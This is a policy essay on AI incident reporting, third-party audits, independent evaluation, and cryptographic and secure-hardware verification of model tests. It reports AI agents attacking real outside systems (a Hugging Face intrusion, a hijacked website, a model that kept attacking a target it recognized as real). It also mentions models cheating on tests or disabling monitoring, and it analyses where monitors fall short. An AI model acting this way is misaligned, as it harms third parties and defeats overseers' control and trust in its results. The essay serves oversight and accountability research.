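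Anthropic's cases are easier to classify. The models were acting on false information from their developer and did not appear to try to deceive it. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, recognized that its target was real and kept attacking. This is worrying, but it fits no category in the law unless someone is hurt. Anthropic's witness at the hearing added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model, and SB 53 encourages but does not require reports about non-frontier models.

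### Short and long deadlines

Anthropic's review is good evidence for fast reporting. It started two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and within a day Anthropic had stopped tests that could have harmed more outsiders. If OpenAI had waited for its full findings, those tests might have continued for weeks. However, Anthropic reacted to a public announcement, and a confidential report to a state office would have had the same effect only if officials had quickly warned other developers.

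The argument for a longer deadline is that early reports are often wrong and take time away from the response. OpenAI's witness said that outside specialists were helping the company work through billions of agent actions, and the number of agents involved became public only in late August. A company that had to explain an incident fully within 72 hours would probably guess or have its lawyers write a report too vague to be wrong.

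But the state laws require only four short items in the first report, which a company can write in an afternoon. Anthropic identified its cases on a Friday, so a 72-hour deadline would have fallen on the Monday when it contacted the victims. California's deadline would have been August 8. Arnold and Llerena suggest that when a full report would interfere with the response, the company could send a simple notice first and the details after it has dealt with the incident. This keeps most of the benefit of a short deadline, as long as the second report is compulsory.

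### What California has received

Nobody outside the government knows how many incident reports California has received since January 2026. Bauer-Kahan asked Snow whether any had come in through the portal. He replied that the office was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents, but gave no number. He had already told the committee that the state's information came from voluntary public disclosures. Seven months after the law took effect, the office had briefed developers on their duties but was still writing its procedures for handling reports.

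Cal OES's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, gives January 1, 2027 as the due date for the first annual summary. That summary should provide the first official count of incidents. A count of zero would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that no reportable incident occurred, that companies read the definition narrowly, or that they failed to look for incidents.

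The summer's events have put pressure on California to change its rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI asked in August for a stronger SB 53. The state's attorney general announced an investigation of the hack, and in September Newsom ordered new safety rules that revive parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

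### Near misses

Near misses are events that could have caused a reportable incident but didn't. The state laws don't require companies to report them, although they are often the only warning. OpenAI noticed irregular activity by its agents in May, about two months before the attack on Hugging Face. Snow told the hearing that the company had seen similar misbehavior in the weeks before the attack and had not fixed the problem in time. If officials had heard about the activity in May, they could have asked what OpenAI was doing to contain its agents, though they might not have known enough to ask the right questions.

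A Cal OES spokesperson defended the narrow definition, telling Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every cyber incident at an AI company. That makes sense for crimes like the theft of payroll data, since the state has little use for reports of them. But in the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents, the models themselves carried out the intrusions, which makes these events much more relevant to the law's purpose.

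A broad duty could still overwhelm the regulator with trivial reports. If the law covered every kind of cheating, including faked results on software tests, and Example Labs' model cheated in 1% of its 1.3 million internal runs, the company would have to file 13,000 reports a quarter. Reading them at 20 minutes each would take eight or nine full-time officials, who could easily miss a serious case among them.

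The number of reports depends mostly on what triggers the duty to report. A duty to report unauthorized access to third parties' systems would have produced three reports from Anthropic's 141,006 runs. It would also have covered the Hugging Face attack, similar cases at Meta, and a May incident in which, according to Reuters, OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website. A small office could read that many reports carefully.

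Ziosi and co-authors count the sorting of incident information among the early choices that will shape California's management of AI risk for years. They expect incidents to become more frequent and more serious. One way to sort them would be to build on Arnold and Llerena's idea of a short notice followed by a full report:

| Event | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent danger to life, whether or not anyone is hurt yet | 24 hours, to emergency services and the AI office | 15 days |
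| Theft of model files, unauthorized access to outsiders' systems, or a model disabling its monitoring | 72 hours | 30 days |
| A model gets past one safeguard but another stops it | None | Quarterly, with a paragraph on each new type of event |
| Minor cheating inside the company | None | Quarterly, as a count |

Under this scheme, Example Labs' 13,000 cases of cheating would take up one line in a quarterly report, but officials would still notice if the number doubled.

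Companies might respond to a broader reporting duty by searching less thoroughly for problems. Anthropic found its three cases because it chose to search old logs, and a company that expected a penalty for each discovery might leave its logs unread. US aviation deals with a similar problem by having pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report within ten days. An AI law could offer companies similar protection for near misses they report promptly, and require them to check a random sample of their logs every quarter.

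## Having outsiders check the reports

Anthropic took eleven months to notice a gap that left 133 million of its contractor chats without biological weapons filters, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog. Until Anthropic disclosed the gap in August 2026, readers of its documents could reasonably have thought the filters covered more than they did. An outsider with access to the company's records might have found the gap sooner.

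### Keeping promises and being safe

Outsiders can audit a developer's compliance or independently evaluate its models. Compliance auditors compare the developer's promises with records, such as votes, dates and filter settings, to check whether it did what the law and its own safety framework require. Independent evaluators test the models, examine the developer's reasoning and form a separate judgment of the danger to check whether the models are as safe as the developer claims.

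A company can pass the audit and fail the evaluation. Suppose Example Labs promises to run 200 test attacks on its misuse filters before each release, and to release a model only if the filters stop 95% of them. The filters stop 192 of the 200 (96%), the safety committee approves the release, and an auditor finds every step in the records. An evaluator then spends two weeks writing new attacks, and 60% of them get through, because the company's own 200 attacks were two years old. A company can also break the law without making anyone less safe, for example by publishing a change to its framework after 45 days instead of 30.

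The result of an audit also depends on which promises the auditor checks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework is weaker than its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy and contains nothing binding on internal use. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, defended the separate framework as necessary for flexibility. If Calvin is right, an auditor could find that Anthropic fully complies with the framework without checking the company's stronger promises.

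Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the discussion of auditing is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about loss of control are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She thinks outsiders should instead act more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk and finding ways to test them. This is a strong objection to auditing vague frameworks but a weaker one to independent evaluation, since an evaluator can find that a model is dangerous even if its developer never made a precise claim about it.

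### The Illinois audit

According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), most of the Illinois act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor start a year later. A company that becomes a large frontier developer after that has 90 days before the audit duty applies.

The details below come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in a version from before final passage.

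- **Independence:** Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the results.
- **Competence:** The auditor must have experience of employing or hiring people with technical expertise in the safety of frontier models.
- **Access:** The auditor gets all the materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer published. The developer may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to work on its premises.
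- **Report:** The auditor states whether the developer "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. It also describes its methods, the information it reviewed and any conflicts of interest.
- **Publication:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general.

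The access rule is the most valuable part. Unlike officials in California, an Illinois auditor can read what the developer redacted and judge whether it had grounds to do so. But Illinois officials receive only the redacted audit report. If the auditor finds that a redaction hides something important, the developer may be able to redact that finding too.

The scope of the audit is less clear. The version of the bill before final passage limits the audit to the section on frameworks, system cards and internal use. Incident reporting is in another section, so an auditor might not have to check whether the developer reported its incidents. Levi and colleagues describe the audit in the signed act more broadly, as covering compliance with "the Act's obligations".

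The section that the auditor must check also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who took the ban seriously would have to check whether the developer's claim of low risk was true, which comes close to an independent evaluation. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so most auditors would probably check only whether the developer had some basis for its claim.

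The act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have developed theirs over decades, but nobody has settled on standards for auditing AI safety. The first auditors will have to decide, for example, whether a developer has substantially complied if it kept 19 of its 20 promises but broke the one to keep its monitoring on.

A weaker federal law would not automatically replace these audits. DWT's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that a developer can meet the Illinois requirements by following a federal standard only if that standard requires audits that are at least as rigorous. Congress could still override the Illinois law altogether.

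### Registered, licensed and assigned

| Measure | Status | Who does the checking | What they check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026; audits from January 2028 | An auditor that the developer chooses | Compliance and internal controls |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Verification organizations and registered auditors | Compliance with state law |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft of June 2026 | A federally licensed organization that the developer chooses | Compliance, and whether the framework is adequate |
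| California ASSURE Act (AB 1) | Introduced December 7, 2026 | Evaluators whom the state assigns | Details still to come as the bill advances |

The two California laws mainly concern the auditing profession. According to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026), SB 813 creates a framework for independent organizations that can assess AI systems and models. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. As StateScoop describes them, neither law requires frontier developers to hire an auditor.

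The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* describes a bill that would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license verification organizations to check both whether a developer followed its framework and whether the framework reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. CAISI could revoke a license if an organization lost its independence or used obsolete methods. The rule on methods is sensible, because AI tests can become too easy within months.

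The draft would also protect verification organizations from claims for losses that an audited model causes. Without this protection, few firms might take the work, since a single catastrophe could bankrupt them. But the risk of a lawsuit also gives firms a reason to be careful, so with this protection, regulators would have to rely more on the threat of losing a license to keep them careful.

California's newest proposal, introduced on December 7 by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who questioned state officials about the Hugging Face attack, goes furthest. Her office's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) proposes placing state-assigned evaluators inside large developers. Developers would have to assess catastrophic risk before using a frontier model internally as well as before releasing it, and the Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency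 orders to contain an incident or disclose information about it. The bill counts a company as large if it spends more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue.

### Government testers

Unlike private testers, government officials with security clearances can compare a model's answers with classified knowledge of how weapons work, or test it against a copy of a military network. In 2024, the US National Nuclear Security Administration began testing Anthropic's models for knowledge of nuclear weapons. Its specialists later gave the company a list of warning signs that revealed no classified details, and Anthropic used the list to build a filter.

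Such testing is still mostly voluntary in the United States. A developer can decline to join the early-access program that the June 2026 executive order set up, and a later president can cancel it. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

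Officials aren't always neutral. A government may want to buy the model it is testing, or it may be in a dispute with the developer, as the Department of War has been with Anthropic. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge official tests. The UK's AI Security Institute avoids much of this problem by publishing its methods and results. For classified tests, an agency could at least publish whether it tested the final version of the model, how long it had, and whether it agreed with the developer's conclusion.

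### Low risk, weak evidence

METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's August risk report shows how an evaluator can accept a conclusion without accepting the argument for it. Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples that the public version left out, and did not use new tests of the models or Anthropic's raw records.

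They agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

An evaluator can call the risk of catastrophe low without having ruled out misalignment. For a misaligned model to cause a catastrophe, it must be inclined to do serious harm, be able to, and avoid being stopped. Suppose the evaluator puts the chance of harmful inclination at 10%, the chance of sufficient capability at 0.5%, and the chance of not being stopped at 50%, each assuming the ones before it. The overall risk is 0.10 × 0.005 × 0.50, or 0.025%. If the next model is much more capable and the chance of sufficient capability rises to 20%, the risk becomes 1%, forty times higher. Better evidence of alignment could lower the chance of harmful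 inclination to 1%, which would reduce the risk to 0.1%.

Ruling out misalignment takes much stronger evidence than Anthropic had. Anthropic gave four arguments that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely. They were based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behavior, the way it trained the new models, and tests of their alignment. If each argument independently cut the chance of misalignment by two thirds, the four together would cut it by a factor of 81. But the arguments may share a weakness. If models can hide bad behavior from every kind of test the company uses, earlier models may have done so too, and all four arguments could reduce the chance little more than one would.

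The withheld examples matter most for the third figure, the chance that nobody stops the model. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In the invented calculation, raising that figure from 50% to 80% would increase the risk from 0.025% to 0.04%. The risk would still be low, so a reader who saw only the overall rating would not know that the evaluator had lost confidence in a safeguard.

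Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to the company's comments. Even an unused veto limits what readers can learn, because they can't know how many critical reviews a company has blocked. A better contract would let the company remove specific secrets but not stop publication.

### Reporting what secret evidence changed

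Reviewers can tell readers how much their conclusions depend on secret evidence without revealing that evidence. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) marked the conclusions that rested on non-public evidence. In a March 2026 review of a report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) listed its public and non-public evidence separately. It had received the redacted passages and answers to about two dozen questions.

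For the November review of automated research, METR had a contractual right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. Without this right, a company could remove a damaging fact and stop the reviewer from saying that anything was missing.

Reviewers can also show how feedback from the company changed their work. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. METR then updated its review to account for changes Anthropic planned to make to the report. It published both versions and listed the differences, so readers could see the original criticism and judge how well Anthropic's planned changes answered it.

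A reviewer can sometimes correct a misleading impression with one number. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". This was not false, but a reader could have taken it to mean a factor of 1.3. The central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of the private indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

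An invented statement for a review of Example Labs' risk report might read:

> We read 14 examples of monitoring failures that the public version omits. Before reading them, we thought the monitoring would catch about 80% of serious violations. We now think it would catch 50% to 70%. We still rate the overall risk as low, mainly because the models' abilities are limited, but that rating would not hold for a much more capable model. The company removed nothing from this paragraph.

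Readers learn from this which way the evidence pointed, how much it mattered and what the conclusion now depends on. An attacker learns that the monitoring is imperfect but not how to avoid it. The reviewers should record the first estimate before they open the secret file, because people who know the answer tend to misremember what they had expected.

### How many records to read

An auditor can learn a lot from a small random sample. If 1% of a developer's records show a fault, each record has a 99% chance of being clean. The chance that 300 random records are all clean is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the auditor has about a 95% chance of finding at least one fault. More generally:

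chance of finding at least one fault = 1 − (1 − p)^n

Here p is the share of records with a fault and n is the number of records the auditor reads. For a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty record, n has to be about 3/p. If a fault affects 0.1% of records, the auditor therefore has to read about 3,000. The total number of records hardly matters, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

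Many runs can have faults even if an auditor finds none in a sample. Example Labs had 1.3 million internal runs in a quarter. If an auditor reads 300 of them and finds nothing wrong, the fault rate is probably below 1%, but 1% would be 13,000 runs. If the rate were 1%, an auditor who recognizes every fault would have a 95% chance of finding at least one in 300 records. An auditor who misses half the faults would have to read about 600 to have the same chance.

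Random samples are a poor way to find rare events. When Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cyber test runs, it found unauthorized access to real systems in six. A random sample of 300 runs would have had about a 1.3% chance of including any of the six, and an auditor would have had to read about 55,000 runs for a 95% chance. To find such cases, an auditor needs software that searches every run for warning signs, such as a connection to an outside network. The auditor also needs to check a random sample of the unflagged runs, as in Example Labs' summary.

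The calculation fails if the company chooses the records. At a fault rate of 1%, Example Labs has 1,287,000 clean runs and could easily hand over 300 of them. Even an honest employee who picks "typical" runs will tend to leave out the strange ones, which the auditor most needs to see.

Random sampling can't make up for an incomplete list of records. An auditor who sampled only Anthropic's ordinary customer chats would never have found the unfiltered contractor chats, however many records they read. The developer should therefore finalize the full list before the auditor draws the sample. The auditor should also compare the list with an independent count, such as billing or computing records. If the computing records show 1.3 million runs and the list has 1.2 million, the auditor should start with the missing 100,000.

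### Who chooses the evaluator

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and compared them to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. The company announced in October that a METR team had started work under these terms. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with Hugging Face.

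Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research center with some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

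The point about authority is the strongest, because a bank can't dismiss its government supervisors. The point about independence is harder to settle. METR has published conclusions that must have been unwelcome to Anthropic, including in the May and October reviews, which is evidence that it isn't simply serving the company's interests. But those reviews don't show what METR would do if it thought it would lose all its access over a harsh finding.

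Financial rules address only some of these problems. Anthropic wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has partnered with Anthropic since 2025 to help businesses adopt Claude. It isn't clear whether the partnership makes Accenture dependent on Anthropic or would count as a "financial interest" under the Illinois law. A developer could be one of a consulting firm's most important partners even if neither owned shares in the other.

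An experiment on pollution audits provides good evidence that assigning auditors helps. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported readings just under the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment in which some factories got randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their work. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories reduced their pollution.

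An AI law could copy this design by having developers pay into a fund and a state office assign the evaluators. The ASSURE Act proposes this way of assigning them. The design would work less neatly for AI than in Gujarat, where a second team can remeasure the smoke from a chimney, because two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model is misaligned. Cotra proposes publishing as much of the underlying evidence and methods as possible, so that other scientists can recognize an evaluator who is too lenient. METR published a description of its methods in the Hugging Face investigation, but not its prompts or code.

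Experts are also scarce, and many have worked for the companies they would evaluate. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, describes leaving Anthropic in late August to join METR. Someone with that background knows where a developer's weak points are likely to be, but may also have to judge former colleagues. Banning all former employees would exclude many of the few people who can do the work. A better rule would require them to sell their shares and, for, say, two years, stay out of reviews of their own past projects.

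If five developers each had an embedded team of eight experts, the teams would require 40 people who understand frontier models and work for none of the developers. Such people are scarce, so it would also help to have ordinary auditors and security specialists check dates, approvals and filter settings, which would leave the experts free to test the models and challenge the developers' reasoning.

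### The auditor as a security risk

An evaluator that works with several developers, as METR does, is an attractive target, because a thief could get secrets from all of them in one place. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, someone stole a key that gave access to public models and used up a substantial amount of credits. In May, attackers systematically probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. The attempt failed, and METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information in either incident. It treated both as near misses and spent more on security.

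The simplest remedy is to keep secrets at the developer's offices. The Illinois law lets developers insist on this and restrict note-taking. But an auditor without notes can't recheck a calculation a month later, and may have trouble defending a disputed finding. A good compromise would be for the developer to keep the auditor's notes and files in a sealed archive on its premises. Only the auditor could open the archive, and the developer would have to preserve it for as long as the audit report.

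Evaluators also need protection from the developer. If the developer can read their notes or messages, it will know what they suspect before they ask. Embedded evaluators should therefore have a separate computer for their drafts, and someone outside the company to call if the developer refuses them access.

### Managed access to a chemical plant

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in 1997, addresses a similar problem. Inspectors need to find out whether a site makes chemical weapons, but it may also contain unrelated trade secrets or military equipment. Any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state. The inspected state must let the team in, but it can limit what the inspectors see under rules called managed access.

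The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers. It may limit the analysis of samples to checking for chemicals on the treaty's lists or their breakdown products. It may ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings to visit instead of visiting all of them, and in exceptional cases it may admit only individual inspectors to part of the site. In return, it must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has hidden is unrelated to the suspected violation. For instance, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway.

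Each of these measures has a close equivalent at an AI developer.

| At a chemical site | At an AI developer |
|---|---|
| Cover sensitive equipment | Hide the parts of a document that give a model's size and training method |
| Test samples only for listed chemicals | Let a program search the logs and report only whether the filters were on |
| Let inspectors choose some of the buildings | Let the auditor draw 300 runs at random |
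| Admit one inspector to a sensitive area | Let one biologist with a security clearance read the weapons questions |
| Show by other means that a covered object is harmless | Keep a training method secret, but let an evaluator test the model before and after that training |

Suppose an auditor wants to check Example Labs' claim that its monitors cover 94% of runs with access to tools. The company commits to a fixed list of these runs, and the auditor draws 1,000 at random. For each one, a program on the company's computers shows only the date, the team and whether monitoring was on, so the auditor never sees the company's code. Cryptography can make the program's output harder to fake. Monitoring was on in 880 of the runs, or 88%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points, so the claim is almost certainly wrong. Seventy of the 120 unmonitored runs came from one team, so the auditor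 knows where to look next.

The convention also limits a state's influence over who inspects it. The head of the treaty organization chooses the team. A state can reject individual inspectors on the general list in advance, but it can't remove anyone from a team after receiving notice of an inspection. An AI law could let a developer object to an evaluator with ties to a competitor, but only before learning who would carry out the next review.

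No state requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 28 years, perhaps because a request amounts to a public accusation. The treaty organization has instead carried out thousands of routine inspections. This is a reason to inspect AI developers regularly, not only when someone suspects a violation.

Chemical inspectors also have agreed lists of chemicals to look for, so their questions about a sample have yes-or-no answers. Managed access therefore suits a compliance audit, in which the auditor knows in advance what to ask. Independent evaluators often don't know this in advance, and an evaluator who could get only yes-or-no answers from the logs might never have learned about the examples that lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring.

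## Checking a test result by cryptography and secure hardware

Suppose a government institute has written 240 multiple-choice questions about biological weapons and wants to test Example Labs' newest model with them. If it uses the company's ordinary service, the questions arrive on Example Labs' computers in readable form. Someone there could train the next model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the institute would have to write a new test. The institute could run the model on its own machines instead, but Example Labs won't hand over the model's weights, the company's most valuable files. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) reports no known case of an outside evaluator receiving a frontier model's weights in readable form to keep a test secret.

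The usual solution is a contract in which the company promises not to keep the questions. The institute can't check that promise, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) found that existing arrangements protect evaluators' secrets especially badly. The public can check even less, because it sees only a score and has to take someone's word that the model got it.

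### Fixing the test in advance

A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string, typically 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one comma gives a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same string, or to recover a long secret file from its string.

Publishing a hash commits the institute to a test without revealing it. If the institute publishes the hash of its questions and answer key on March 1, a court or another evaluator can read the file in private in June, calculate its hash and compare the two. If the institute had replaced ten easy questions with harder ones after seeing the model's answers, the hashes would differ. Example Labs can commit to its model's weights in the same way.

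Short files need extra protection. If a company commits to a document that contains only "pass" or "fail", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches the published hash. The company can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it, then revealing the number together with the file. Publishing hashes of a test's correct answers, as *Hashmarks* (2023) proposed for sensitive subjects, also makes guessing a risk, because many answers are only a word or two long.

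A hash can't show which test the model actually took. For that, the two sides need evidence about the computer that ran it.

### Running the test in sealed hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. The chip encrypts the enclave's memory with a key it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The manufacturer also builds a secret signing key into each chip and publishes a certificate that anyone can use to check the chip's signatures. The chip uses this key to sign a hash of all the software running in the enclave. An outsider can use this signed statement, called an attestation, to check exactly which program will handle their data. The outsider supplies a fresh random number for the chip to include in the statement, so that nobody can pass off an old statement as a new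 one.

The steps in the table adapt the procedures of Trask and colleagues and of Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*.

| Step | What Example Labs learns | What the institute learns | What they have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree on the rules: one attempt per question, marking by software, and only totals come out | The number and format of the questions | How to send the model a question | That the other side brings its real model or test |
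| 2. Publish hashes of the model, the questions and the marking code | Two strings, for the questions and the marking code | One string, for the model | The hash function |
| 3. Start the enclave and check its attestation | Which software is running | The same | The chip maker, and whoever verifies the signature |
| 4. Review and approve each other's code | The marking code, except for hidden parts | The code that runs the model, except for hidden parts | The program that checks the hidden parts |
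| 5. Send in the model and the questions, both encrypted | Nothing new | Nothing new | That the chip has no flaw that lets someone read its memory |
| 6. Run the test and mark it | How long it took | How long it took | The code that both sides approved |
| 7. Publish the signed score and shut the enclave down | The score | The score | Nobody new |

The fourth step is the most awkward, because both sides' code may contain trade secrets. Trask and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only operations from an approved list, such as adding two tables of numbers, and that nothing on the list can send data out of the enclave, so the institute can approve code it can't fully read. Each side can also share a fake version of its files, such as a dummy model that accepts questions in the right format, to help the two sides write compatible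 code.

Before the run, the enclave hashes the files it has received and compares them with the hashes from the second step. The published result might read:

> Model 7c1e… took test 93ab…, which was marked with code 40d2…. It gave 146 correct answers out of 240 (61%), 9 refusals and 4 unreadable answers. This was run 1 of 1, on June 3.

Schnabl and colleagues would put this statement in a public log. Any reader could then confirm that a genuine chip signed it and that the hashes match the ones published earlier.

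The result includes "Run 1 of 1" because an accurate signed score can still mislead. Trask and colleagues cite a developer that tested 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published the one that scored best. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) identifies the developer as Meta. In a test of dangerous skills, a company would want to publish the lowest score. If a model has an even chance of answering each of 240 questions correctly, the lowest of ten runs will typically be about five percentage points below its average. Both sides should therefore log each run before it starts. The log should also show unfinished runs, because whoever launches the enclave can switch it off partway through.

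### From GPT-2 to Gemini

The earliest trial between two organizations used stand-ins for the secret model and the secret test data. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe how in 2024 Anthropic, the UK's AISI and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, tested the small, public GPT-2 model on five rows of a public biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the rest was spent writing, reviewing and approving the code.

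Schnabl and colleagues ran a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B, on three standard benchmarks with 500 prompts each. Their enclave had no graphics chip, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of that 48-fold difference came from the lack of a graphics chip, since the enclave itself little more than doubled the cost.

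Newer graphics chips have their own enclaves, which removes most of this penalty. In August 2026, Google let two outside bodies test a proprietary model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on a single NVIDIA H100 chip with this protection. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, used prompts that no model had processed before. They came from a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons and covered subjects including cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts about harmful content. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* explains that neither evaluator could see the weights and that Google could see neither the prompts nor the responses. Trask and colleagues put the extra computing at under 5%, but this figure comes from NVIDIA's measurements of the chip, not from the pilot.

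The pilot showed that two organizations will trust an enclave with real secrets, but it didn't produce a score the public could check. AVERI's staff decrypted and marked the answers themselves. According to MINT Research, AVERI gave Google a confidential report and nobody published a safety score. A chip can verify only what happens inside it, so when people mark the answers elsewhere, readers have to trust the markers. Software can mark the institute's multiple-choice test inside the enclave, but marking essays about laboratory methods would require human experts or another AI model, which could make mistakes.

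The pilot also depended heavily on Google. An enclave is meant to be safe unless the cloud company and the chip maker conspire. In this pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud, and provided the service that signed and verified the attestation. Some of Google's code remained proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it or confirm that it used only approved operations. AVERI knowingly accepted these limitations. For a test of biological weapons knowledge, the institute would do better to insist on a cloud company with no stake in the result and to verify the chip's signature itself.

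The next obstacle is model size. Flash Lite was the cheapest model in a 2025 family, and it fits on one chip. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, needs 1,000 gigabytes of memory. That requires at least 13 chips like the one in the pilot, exchanging encrypted data. Trask and colleagues name such clusters as their next step. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, expect the method to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies, which are the cases where the largest models are of most interest.

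Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in enclaves that manufacturers then had to repair. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on chips from different manufacturers, so that readers can choose which signature to believe. This makes a false score less likely but a leak more likely. If each of two enclaves has an independent 2% chance of being broken, the chance that someone can forge both results is only 0.04%, but the chance that someone can steal the model or the questions from at least one enclave is about 4%.

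### Proof without trusting a chip

A zero-knowledge proof is a file that lets a reader check, without seeing the secret inputs, that someone did a computation correctly. The reader has to trust the mathematics and the program that checks the proof, but not a chip maker or a cloud company.

It may seem impossible to check a computation without repeating it, but there are shortcuts. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers. Suppose a company claims that table A times table B equals table C, and each table has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns. Repeating the work takes about a trillion small multiplications. A checker can instead choose a column of 10,000 random numbers, r, and test whether

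A × (B × r) = C × r

This takes only about 300 million multiplications. The two sides always match if C is correct. Proof systems do arithmetic with a limited set of numbers, and if that set has two billion numbers, a table with any error has at most a one in two billion chance of passing. The company can't tailor its error to the check, because it has to commit to C with a hash before anyone chooses r.

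A full proof chains many such checks together, from the prompt to the answer. The company mixes random numbers into whatever it reveals, so the checker learns that the two sides match but not what A, B and C contain. The proof doesn't need a live checker either, because the company calculates r from the hash of its own commitments and can't steer r toward a convenient value.

These proofs have improved quickly. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) timed an older system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, which works on a 400-billion-parameter model. The same month, Solberg's *Sable* (2026) presented a system for smaller open models and compared it with FlashProve.

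| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | Llama 4 Maverick, 400.7 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-32B, about 32 billion parameters |
| Speed on one graphics chip | About 111 tokens per second | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds, for 6.4 cents |
| Computing compared with ordinary use | 70 to 95 times | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| What one proof covers | By default, a single token of the answer | The whole reply |
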